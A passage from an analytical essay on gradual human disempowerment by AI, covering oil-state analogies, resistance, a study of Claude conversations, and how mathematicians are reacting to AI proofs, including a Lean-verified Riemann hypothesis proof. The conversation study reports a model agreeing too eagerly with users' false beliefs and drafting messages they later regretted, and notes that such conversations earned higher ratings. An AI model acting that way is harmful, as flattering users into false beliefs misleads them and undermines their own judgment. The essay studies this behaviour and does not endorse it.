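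His main reason for hope is that people would have AI advisers of their own, which could warn them about what was happening and help them keep governments in check. He worries that this might not be enough, because plenty of people could see the First World War coming but couldn't coordinate to stop it. Governments might also keep the most capable systems for themselves and give citizens weaker ones that refuse to help organise an effective protest.

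Oil-dependent states offer a way to test part of this argument. *Position* (2026), a paper that favours taxing AI use, makes the comparison with countries such as Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela. Political scientists call them rentier states because they earn most of their income from a natural resource rather than from their citizens' work. According to this theory, rulers who don't need taxpayers don't have to bargain with them.

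Saudi Arabia and Oman fit the theory fairly well. Their monarchs hold most of the political power and have used oil money to give citizens public jobs, subsidised fuel and free health care. This looks like relative disempowerment, since citizens live comfortably but have little say in government. It is weaker evidence for absolute disempowerment.

Other countries fit this pattern less well. Norway was a democracy when it discovered its oil in 1969, and it still is. Venezuela relied on oil through about forty years of democracy before its government became authoritarian. So the effect of oil money seems to depend partly on which institutions exist when it arrives, which is encouraging for countries that are democracies now. But Norway is not a full test either, because most Norwegian adults work outside the oil industry and pay taxes.

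The Gulf states also show that being needed does not guarantee influence. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work but have less influence than citizens. Employers can replace foreign workers fairly easily, and the state can send them home.

Mowshowitz agrees with Kulveit and colleagues' overall argument but doubts that taxes are so important to it. He thinks governments listen to people mainly because people can strike, rebel or stop turning up. If he is right, the comparison with oil states understates the danger. An oil state still needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, any of whom might refuse an order, whereas AI might replace them as well.

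In another way, the comparison with oil overstates the danger. Oil is fixed in place, so whoever controls the land gets the money. People can copy an AI model, as Cowen emphasises, so one ruler might find it harder to monopolise the wealth. But if the value lies in the data centres and power stations needed to run the model, rather than in the model itself, a ruler could seize them about as easily as an oil field.

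### Would people resist?

Jedlička's main complaint is that gradual scenarios leave out the people who would fight back. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues as well as Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes a future where many smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. In both scenarios, he says, feedback only makes things worse. Real societies also have feedback that slows a trend, because people who are losing out interpret what is happening to them, organise and try to stop it.

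Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. A more recent example is the Hollywood writers who went on strike for rules about AI. He points out that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may put them in a better position to organise than earlier workers.

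He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has a tradition of regulating markets and protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party has tight control over how companies use AI. He therefore thinks a single slide into what Kulveit and colleagues call "global and permanent" disempowerment is unlikely. He even thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could alone cause an upheaval that changes or prevents its development. He calls this a social singularity.

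Jedlička is right that the scenarios include too little about resistance, but resistance may fail. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact often didn't last, that some paths could still end in disempowerment, and that a government that suppresses a revolt may end up stronger.

Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI because studios could not make new shows without them. A similar strike will have less force if machines learn to write good scripts. The bottleneck example implies that experts can resist most effectively just before machines take over the last of their work, but that is also when they are earning $250 an hour and have the least reason to stop working.

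Differences between countries help only if those that keep people in charge can withstand competition from those that don't. Mowshowitz expects them to lose out. This may be true of military competition, because a country that loses a war may lose its institutions too, but it is less clear for economic competition. Many countries are much poorer than their neighbours and still govern themselves, so voters could accept slower growth to keep human judges, doctors and scientists. How much disempowerment to expect depends heavily on the economic cost of that choice, which neither Jedlička nor Kulveit and colleagues estimate.

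### Evidence from real conversations

Researchers can study how people already defer to AI, though nobody can yet observe a society that no longer needs its people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Most of the work took place at Anthropic. Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote the paper, had also worked on the one by Kulveit and colleagues.

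The study is about "situational disempowerment." People are disempowered in this sense if they have false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would destroy a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into judging wildlife less important than she really thinks it is, or draft a public comment for her that does not reflect her views.

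A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". The researchers used software that groups and summarises conversations so they did not have to read private messages. More than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels.

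The ratings mostly describe the potential for disempowerment, since it is rarely clear from a transcript what a person truly values or does next. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three types, appearing in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). Usually the model had agreed too eagerly with something the user already believed, for example that the government was spying on them. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and for distorted actions each appeared in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations.

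Some conversations contained signs that the harm had actually happened. In about 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to adopt false beliefs, and in 0.018 per cent they acted in ways they seemed to regret, such as sending a partner a message that Claude had written. A typical comment was "It wasn't me." The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

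Even at these low rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs. The rates also varied by topic. Around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user became more common over the year. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the models had changed, different people were leaving ratings, or users had become more willing to confide in Claude. These conversations got a thumbs up more often than average, which is worrying if developers train models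 to get good ratings.

The study by Sharma and colleagues doesn't measure the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It covers only one company's consumer product. Because it treats each conversation separately, it would miss the slow growth of trust that *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* warns about. It also has no data on who has jobs, whom governments listen to or who decides what to research. Sharma and colleagues describe the loss in Kulveit and colleagues' paper as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what they studied.

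The study's findings suggest a way people could lose influence even if no machine does harm. People will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they have to compete with independent machines. If the people in those teams let the AI make their value judgments, and the teams still outperform everyone else, a growing share of the economy's work will reflect values that nobody holds. The study doesn't test whether this is happening.

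A person can also experience one kind of disempowerment without any of the other. Sharma and colleagues do not count the loss of a skill as disempowering in itself. Someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars still gets where she wants to go. A mathematician who asks Claude for a proof, checks it and publishes it with full credit has true beliefs and is acting on her own values. By this measure she is not disempowered, even if her university no longer needs her.

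## What happened to people in fields where machines overtook them?

Machines overtook chess and Go players long before they overtook mathematicians. Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In 2016 Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, lost four games out of five to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo. People still play both games. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, the mathematician Matt Baker (2026) expects his colleagues to carry on with mathematics for the same reason people still play. But chess players never had to produce anything that anyone else needed, so their experience may be a poor guide for people paid by universities to do research.

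### Chess and Go

Chess has done well as a pastime since 1997. Chess.com announced its hundred-millionth member in December 2022, and the two players in the 2024 world championship match competed for $2.5 million. Machines may have contributed little to this. The membership figure counts accounts, many of them idle, and much of the growth came when people were stuck at home during the pandemic and watching *The Queen's Gambit*, a television series about a chess prodigy. Still, people kept playing even though a phone could beat the world champion. They also watch human games far more than the online games between chess programs, which play far better than any human.

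Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019, at 36, and told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also fallen out with South Korea's professional Go association, so AlphaGo may not have been his only reason. No machine had taken his place in tournaments, and he could have kept earning a living from the game, but he had lost the hope of being the best at it. Kasparov lost that hope too, but he kept playing chess for another eight years after a machine beat him.

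Professional Go players who kept playing made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the researchers used a superhuman program to compare the player's estimated chance of winning with the chance after the program's own choice. Professionals also tried more moves that nobody had played in the same position before, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves.

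Some of the improvement may be imitation, because a player who memorises the openings a program rates highly will score well when a program judges the play. Shin and colleagues measured how well professionals played, but not whether they enjoyed it or how many young people wanted to join them. In South Korea, Myongji University stopped admitting students to its department of Go studies from 2025, citing its finances and the falling number of players. That fall began before AlphaGo, so machines are at most part of the explanation.

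Mathematicians may use computer programs and tournament chess players may not, so the forms of chess that allow computers are a closer comparison. In 2005 two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. For some years a person who knew when to overrule the machine could make a team stronger, but the programs improved until they rarely needed overruling. The international federation for correspondence chess, in which players have days to choose a move, permits programs, and nearly every game in its recent world championship finals has been a draw. Mathematicians who get better results by guiding Claude, as Klainerman does, may be at the same stage as the amateurs of 2005.

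### Is research like a game?

Boston Review criticised an argument that had spread among mathematicians: AI mastered Go, which people had said was impossible, and mathematics is also a kind of game, so AI will master mathematics. The conclusion has held up better than the argument. Mathematics differs from Go in important ways. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the German Mathematical Society said in November that mathematics is not a closed system like a board game. Some people argue instead that mathematicians will be fine because chess players were, but this also relies on comparing mathematics to a board game.

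Chess players were fine partly because organisers kept machines out of their competitions. The world champion would lose to a chess program on a phone, but keeps the title because only people may compete for it. Mathematics has no such rule. Once someone settles a conjecture, with or without a machine, it is settled for everybody, and there is no separate prize for the first human proof.

*Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026) describes a panel discussion in which Bryna Kra of Northwestern University argued that mathematicians should stop caring who is first. Michael Hopkins of Harvard replied that "people are going to want to be pioneers". Kra answered that they could be pioneers in other ways, such as explaining how a proof came about. Some people would find that satisfying, but those who want to make discoveries themselves might not.

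A human-only league for mathematics would also be hard to police, whereas chess organisers can search players for phones. DeepTech describes a research group and a visitor who all agreed to work together, without AI, on a problem the group had struggled with for months. A few days later the visitor emailed the head of the group a complete proof written by an AI.

Spectators and sponsors pay chess players to play, so a machine that plays better is no substitute, but a drug company pays chemists for a molecule and doesn't mind who finds it. *Mathematics may shift to more closely resemble the humanities because of AI* includes a remark by Ronen Eldan, a mathematician who left the Weizmann Institute for OpenAI. He recalled a colleague's prediction that mathematicians would become like pianists, who play other people's compositions but still draw an audience. Pianists can sell tickets, though,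 and it is hard to imagine many people paying to watch a mathematician work through a proof. Even in chess, only a small number of players live on prize money, and many of the others coach.

Pure mathematics is closer to a game than drug research is. Baker quotes Tao's remark that mathematicians seldom pose problems because they badly want the answers. A funder who valued the effort more than the answer could pay people to work on problems that a machine could solve, much as parents pay for piano lessons when recordings are free. But a published proof spoils an open problem in a way that a recording doesn't spoil a child's practice. The work would also be closer to play, which may or may not make up for no longer being needed.

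### A survey of young mathematicians

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 29, 2026), a survey by three graduate students at MIT, is the fullest evidence about how mathematicians are reacting to AI. They had planned to survey only their own department before writing to it about the problems AI was causing, but the questionnaire spread to nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. In all, 268 graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) answered anonymously.

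Most of them had become gloomier. The percentages below leave out people who skipped a question. They come from Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) and Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026).

| Question | Gloomier answer | Brighter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with a couple of months earlier | 69.9% lower | 9% higher |
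| Difficulty of getting a post that can lead to a permanent job | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 54.8% dislike it | 31% like it |

Many used AI anyway. Of those who described how they used it, 85 per cent searched the literature, 68 per cent looked for mistakes and 54 per cent proved particular results, while 13 per cent had generated complete proofs. According to DeepTech, more than 60 per cent paid for subscriptions themselves. About 17 per cent, or roughly 45 people, spent $200 a month on ChatGPT's most expensive version, mostly for fear of falling behind colleagues who had it. If everyone buys it for that reason, they all pay $200 a month and none of them gains an advantage over the others.

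Eighty-six respondents said they would be "very unhappy" if an AI solved a problem they were working on, and 6 said they would be "very happy". Some had stopped discussing unfinished work at conferences or listing future directions in their papers, because a rival with a good model might solve those problems within days. Others said their supervisors now told them to take their questions to an AI, or sent them AI-written proofs to check.

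Respondents chose whether to take part, and people who are upset about AI have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. If only half of young mathematicians had really become less likely to stay, the discouraged would need to be about 2.3 times as likely to respond as everyone else to produce a figure of 70 per cent. If the true share were 30 per cent, they would need to be more than five times as likely. The smaller difference is easy to believe, so it is less certain than the percentages suggest that most young mathematicians are discouraged. But the response would have to be very skewed for the discouraged to be only a small minority.

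The career question also recorded the direction of the change but not its size, so a student whose chance of staying fell from 90 per cent to 85 counts the same as one whose chance fell from 60 to 5. Although 81 per cent had considered changing their plans because of AI, fewer than one in ten had decided to, and people who consider leaving a profession often stay.

The question also did not ask for a cause. *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (Powell, 2026) reports that fewer young researchers in the United States were planning academic careers amid changes to research funding and to policy on international students. Some mathematicians would have become gloomier even without AI. But the other questions do mention AI, and the answers to those are just as bleak.

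Almost all respondents answered the survey before OpenAI's release of October 6, and all of them answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Opinion was already changing quickly. In March, a doctoral student advised others in *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) not to worry too much, but added that the advice might be out of date for later readers. Respondents may feel worse now, or they may have got used to the changes.

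No better data existed in October. *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (Hagen, 2026) invited mathematicians to write at length about their views and circumstances, but Hagen described it as a structured discussion and not a rigorous survey. When a reader asked for proper statistics, Hagen replied that others were planning a survey with help from social scientists.

Evidence from other sciences is even thinner, and the best-known study can't be relied on. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, published a paper that appeared to show that AI helped scientists at a large company discover more materials but made most of them less satisfied with their work. In 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings. People still cite the result, perhaps because it matches what they expected.

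### Anger, grief and relief

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a meeting of about 150 students, postdocs and professors in a classroom at the University of California, Berkeley, two days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. The speaker, Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for the AI company Axiom Math, warned the students that they might be "graduating into a profession that might not even exist" and told them to brace. They interrupted every slide with questions. When Ono said that mathematicians would do their "very best" to prevent the future the students feared, one student, whose hands were trembling, demanded to know what their best would be. The article doesn't include Ono's answer, and theHigherGeometer (2026), in a post quoting the exchange, wanted to know it too.

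Mathematicians with secure jobs find it easier to be cheerful. Baker has used AI to prove and formalise theorems, write software, prepare teaching notes and understand ideas that interest him. He writes that, at his stage of his career, he would be thrilled to freeze the present moment. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect AI to redirect mathematicians toward judgment, explanation and a shared culture, without making them obsolete. They find the prospect of so much new mathematics extremely exciting but say it has serious drawbacks. According to DeepTech, the Fields medallist Shing-Tung Yau called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a good omen.

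Some established mathematicians are grieving too, so job security doesn't explain everything. Scott Aaronson, of the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that he never again expects to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". Josephine Yu, a colleague of Baker's, had felt part of a conversation among people that had gone on for thousands of years, and she now expects machines to dominate it. She compares AI-generated mathematics to an album of AI-generated songs by her favourite band, which she would not buy. Aaronson's complaint is about obsolescence, but Yu could have made hers even if universities had guaranteed every mathematician a job for life.

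Miek Messerschmidt, a senior lecturer in Johannesburg, gave Claude a math problem he had been unable to solve, and it found a solution within 30 minutes. He told Coda Story that he was both relieved to escape a dead end and disconcerted by what the machine could do.

### Theorems as currency

The mathematician David Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, thinks AI could destroy mathematics as a profession while hardly affecting it as a way of understanding things. He distinguishes "official math", the system of axioms, deductions and theorems, from "secret math", the intuition people use to make sense of that system and extend it. Mathematicians care deeply about this intuition, but they award jobs for official math. Under the unwritten rules Bessis describes, mathematicians get no credit for definitions, explaining other people's work counts against them, and the best posts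 go to whoever proved the hardest theorems.

Bessis gives his own work as an example. One of his favourite results is a theorem in a paper he never submitted to a journal. The theorem was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and inventing definitions that would let him express it. He then used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture about complex reflection groups, which are collections of symmetries. He published that result in a leading journal, and it permanently raised his standing, though he thinks he became a better mathematician by inventing the definitions.

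Committees therefore used theorems to reward qualities that they could not measure directly, since theorems were scarce, hard to fake and easy to count. *Math after AI* (2026) explains that solving an open problem was the easiest way to show that you had done something both new and interesting. If a student with a good AI subscription can produce a theorem in an afternoon, a committee can no longer judge from a list of theorems who understands the subject, even though understanding is as valuable as ever.

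AI has begun to make it harder to evaluate mathematicians by their publications. Baker, who sits on several editorial boards, sees a consensus forming that journals should judge the mathematics and ignore how much of it an AI produced. He agrees, but points out that someone else will then have to work out what the human contributed. Hiring committees used to rely on journals for that.

*What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, from Washington University in St. Louis, separates the threat to mathematicians' careers from the threat to what mathematics does for the world. AI could reduce the number of jobs for mathematicians while making careful standards of proof more important, or it could leave the subject with little substance while departments carry on as usual. Bessis is worried about the threat to careers.

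The answers to the MIT survey only partly fit Bessis's argument. Respondents most often said they had chosen mathematics to understand a field deeply and to create or appreciate beauty, with solving problems third. If AI barely affects understanding, they should still have their main reason for doing research, yet 77 per cent had lost motivation. Perhaps they are worried about jobs, as Bessis would predict. But they may also get their understanding from trying to solve problems, in which case the two kinds of mathematics are harder to separate than he suggests.

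Bessis's own example raises the same doubt. The conjecture brought him credit for his definition, but it also tested whether the definition was useful. Many elegant definitions lead nowhere, and his proved useful by helping to settle a question that others had failed to settle. Etingof and Gerovitch would have committees rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring. Those may reveal understanding better than a list of papers does, but they also favour confident speakers and people the committee already knows, whereas a shy student at an obscure university could once prove a hard theorem and be fairly sure that somebody would notice.

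### Training successors

Daniel Litt gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics" at OpenAI's offices in August. In his worst case, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports, AI produces so much advanced research that nobody has much reason to keep human experts, and their expertise disappears. He thinks this is unlikely. A milder version, in which a field still needs experts but stops producing them, is easier to believe.

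Each decision that leads there can make sense to the person who makes it. A respondent to the MIT survey compared a postdoc, at $40,000 a year, with $2,000 worth of AI for a professor. The professor who chooses the AI gets more results for less money. But postdocs also become the next professors, usually at other universities, so the department that pays for their training gets little of the benefit. When postdocs were the cheapest way to get research done, departments trained successors without having to care about the future of the field.

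A shortage of experts would become visible too late to prevent. Suppose a field has 1,000 experts with careers of 30 years, so that about 33 retire each year, and it will always need 300 of them to check, explain and teach. If it takes on nobody new, it will have enough experts for 21 years. But if training an expert takes ten years, the field has to start training people again after 11. It would then still have more than 630 experts, about twice as many as it needs, so a request for money to train more would probably be turned down.

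Students can also turn away from a field while employers are still hiring, because they choose careers based on forecasts that may be wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Hospitals kept training them, and many still struggle to hire enough. If medical students had avoided radiology because of Hinton's prediction, the shortage would be worse.

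Mathematicians face a version of this now. Tenured professors often suggest that people will move from proving theorems to digesting the proofs that machines produce. According to DeepTech, more than half of the survey's respondents would leave if that were the only work left. Some thought the idea was easy to accept for people with permanent jobs, and asked who would fund a whole generation to explain machines' proofs, especially if machines might soon explain them too. If too few people could explain proofs, those who remained could earn more, as in the example of the last tenth of the work, but better pay may not attract people who came to mathematics for something else. *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”* (Lozano-Robledo, 2026) urged tenured mathematicians to read an anonymous doctoral student's post on who the next mathematicians will be, because many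 students think the same way.

Those who stay may learn less. Yu says that graduate students need time and space to struggle, and that AI is "burning the ladders for the next generation". Supervisors used to give beginners the easier problems, but a machine can now often solve these first. Go players don't have this problem, because two beginners can play a full game against each other no matter how good the programs are. A young mathematician can practise on solved problems but can't publish the results, and will need publications to get the next job as long as hiring committees count them.

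Whether this matters depends on what mathematics is for. Aougab (2026) argues in *Navigating the AI crisis* that if the only goal were to produce truths, society should divide its mathematics budget among people, computer models and planks of wood according to how many truths each can produce. But Aougab thinks mathematics is by definition a human practice, which cannot continue unless people have the chance to study it. Someone who wants only the theorems could accept a world without young mathematicians, provided people were no longer needed to check that the machines had answered the right question.

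Teaching gives mathematicians some protection that chess players never had. Baker notes that universities employ most mathematicians because so many undergraduates take mathematics courses. A department that needs someone to teach calculus to 300 engineers will keep hiring, whatever mathematical results OpenAI publishes. But it may stop hiring researchers, because a lecturer with no time for research costs less and can teach the same course.

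## Can people still understand what machines discover?

Many professors expect young mathematicians to make a living by explaining machines' proofs. The hardest test of that idea so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge found with Claude and released on November 20, 2026. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code with no explanatory paper. Within a day, Lean's maintainers were certain the proof was correct. But Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

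### The hypothesis and the search for a proof

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula predicts roughly how many there are below any number *x*. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, limits how much the true count can differ from the prediction. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that no better limit is possible.

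For example, there are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes below 10²⁰. The hypothesis guarantees that the predicted count is off by less than 1.9 × 10¹⁰, so about its first eight digits are right. OpenAI's October result, which ruled out zeros of the zeta function to the right of 7/8, allowed an error of roughly 3 × 10¹⁷, or about 14 per cent of the count. Alpöge also proved a generalised hypothesis, which gives similar limits for primes in regular sequences, such as those that end in 7.

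The proof is distantly related to an argument that the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to count the solutions of certain equations. Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. If its degree is 100, it has at most 100 zeros, so there can be at most 100 solutions. If every solution is a tenfold zero, as 3 is for (*x* − 3)¹⁰, each one counts as ten of those 100 zeros, so there can be at most 10 solutions.

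Prime numbers have no obvious equivalent of a tenfold zero. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in a simple case, and Alpöge steered the work toward a setting where they could use it repeatedly. Claude then proposed handling the primes up to *X* by chaining together about √*X* theta lifts, which are a standard construction in number theory. Each lift takes the place of one more repeated zero, and the primes up to a million need about a thousand lifts. Alpöge picked this suggestion as the one most likely to astonish other mathematicians.

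Alpöge had trouble keeping up after that. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote. By his own account, he has little expertise in some of the theory the proof relies on, and he released the proof before he had mastered it.

### What the checkers established

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked Alpöge's code. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two separate programs confirmed that its final theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

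Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, describes his own checks of the proof in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). He found that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker found no errors in any of the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on.

Referees never examine an ordinary paper this strictly, and a proof that people can read may still be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had already spent months on it, but within about eight hours, readers had written to Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked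 in Lean* (2026).

Alpöge's announcement mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and many news outlets repeated the figure. Three days later he said it was a joke, and that he had made the text as long as he could because he finds big numbers funny. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages.

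Even the Lean code was far longer than necessary. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that volunteers tried to shorten it by deleting the parts that the final theorem never used, but this removed at most 8 per cent and left code that would not compile. They also found that the final argument itself took up only 6.6 per cent of the code. Most of the rest built the tools for it, including well-known theories that nobody had yet written in Lean.

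On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a complete rewrite, also made with Claude. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. A person reading one line a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 140 years to read the original. The readable edition would take two and a half years and the compact one less than eight months, though the compact one is probably harder to follow.

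### Knowing that, knowing why, and using the reason

Someone who has only watched the proof checker Lean accept a proof that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² knows that the rule is true, but not why. Laying out pebbles in squares shows the reason, because each odd number forms an L-shaped border that turns one square into the next.

A person who fully understands the idea can use it elsewhere, which they couldn't do if they knew only that Lean had verified the claim about odd numbers. For example, you can enlarge a cube of blocks in the same way, by adding a layer to three of its faces. Starting from one block, the layers contain 7, 19 and 37 blocks, so 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 must be a cube, and it is 64, or 4 × 4 × 4.

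Everyone now knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and this has some uses already. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, which was certain to give the right answer only if the generalised hypothesis held. In a version that Eric Bach later refined, a computer can settle the matter for a 100-digit number by repeating a simple calculation with about 106,000 small numbers. That test is now certain, and a programmer can use it without having heard of theta lifts. (Programmers already had other reliable tests, so little changes in practice.)

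People know much less about why the hypothesis is true. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two steps that experts understand well. The estimate shows that a certain weighted sum over primes cannot grow too large over long stretches of numbers. A zero to the right of the line at 1/2 would push the sum above that limit, so there are none there and, by symmetry, none to the left.

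The estimate is the hard part. Within two days of the announcement, Rubinstein drafted a 265-page guide to the proof in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from Claude and two other companies' AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from the estimate but does not prove the estimate, which it reduces to thirteen statements that still need proofs in ordinary mathematical language. On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne explain the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

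Applying the ideas behind the proof to other problems will probably take longest. Alpöge expects the method to settle an even more general hypothesis, and other number theorists have begun to discuss what the new ideas might lead to. Torres reports that Scott Aaronson thinks it will take years to extract those ideas from the code. Claude may well be the first to use them, since it has already rewritten the whole proof.

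### Is the truth enough?

The American mathematician William Thurston thought that mathematicians exist to produce "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves", a line Bessis quotes in his essay. Thurston learned this partly from a mistake he described in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). In the early 1970s he proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject, and some were advising students to stay away because Thurston was solving all its open problems.

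Thurston thought people had left the field because his papers recorded his theorems but gave outsiders little access to how he thought about them, not because he had used up the interesting questions. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching people his way of thinking, and that field grew. A machine that publishes hundreds of proofs at once could drive people away from a subject in the same way, even if plenty of good questions remain.

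The opposite view is that a true answer is worth having no matter who finds it or whether anyone can follow the reasons. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger came close to this view in *Theorems for a Price* (1993). He imagined a future paper announcing that Goldbach's conjecture is true with a probability above 0.99999, and that complete certainty would cost $10 billion. On this view, a theorem is information, and people should decide how much certainty about it is worth paying for.

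The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians prize proofs because a proof gives them a reason to believe something without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, a reader can check every step alone. Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because Lean has verified a proof of it has no such reason, although anybody with a suitable computer can repeat the check.

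The phrase "in principle" matters here. Most mathematicians believe Fermat's Last Theorem because they trust the specialists who have read Wiles's proof, and few will ever check it themselves. But those specialists can teach the proof to a determined student and tell other mathematicians which of Wiles's ideas might help with their own problems. So far nobody can do the same for the whole of Alpöge's proof, so "empty" fairly describes what most people have got from it, though perhaps only for now.

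Thurston and Zeilberger disagree more about who will make the next discoveries than about the value of truth. People need to understand the reasons behind earlier discoveries to make new ones. If machines make the new ones instead, human understanding may no longer be useful for research, and its defenders have to explain what else it is good for.

### Earlier proofs that nobody could survey

People accepted proofs that no one could check by hand long before 2026. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map in which neighbouring countries must differ. They showed that every map contains at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. A computer then spent more than 1,000 hours confirming that none of these arrangements can appear in a smallest map that needs five colours, so no such map exists. Thurston thought the proof was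 controversial because people wanted to understand the theorem as well as know that it was true, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was right.

Proofs written entirely by people can also be too long for one person to understand. The proof classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, fills more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred mathematicians. Perhaps nobody has ever understood all of it, but every part was written by someone who understood that part.

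Appel and Haken understood their strategy completely, and the computer only worked through the cases. The biggest change from the earlier proofs to the Riemann proof is that the machine contributed some of the main ideas, and the person working with it could not follow all of them.

Machines can now also help people understand proofs by shortening them. Mathematicians needed about 20 years to cut the list of arrangements for the four colour theorem to 633, while Sernau and his colleagues shortened the Riemann proof more than 200-fold in five days. But people still can't check any proof of the four colour theorem by hand, so making a proof much shorter doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand it.

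### Can machines teach people what they know?

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so some of its chess knowledge did not come from people. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach some of this knowledge to four grandmasters. They searched the program's internal calculations for patterns that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They dropped patterns that were just as easy to find in human games, and those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples.

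Each grandmaster first chose moves in positions that illustrated several of the remaining patterns. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, and finally tried new positions with the same patterns. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the last round than in the first. This took little time, since each player saw only a few dozen positions.

Four players are too few to show how large the effect is, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the kinds of moves AlphaZero tends to choose. The researchers had selected only the patterns that were easiest to teach. The study is therefore good evidence that people can learn something from a superhuman machine, but it cannot show how much of the machine's knowledge they cannot learn. The players also learned what to do from examples, which may not be enough for a mathematician who needs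 to know why a result is true.

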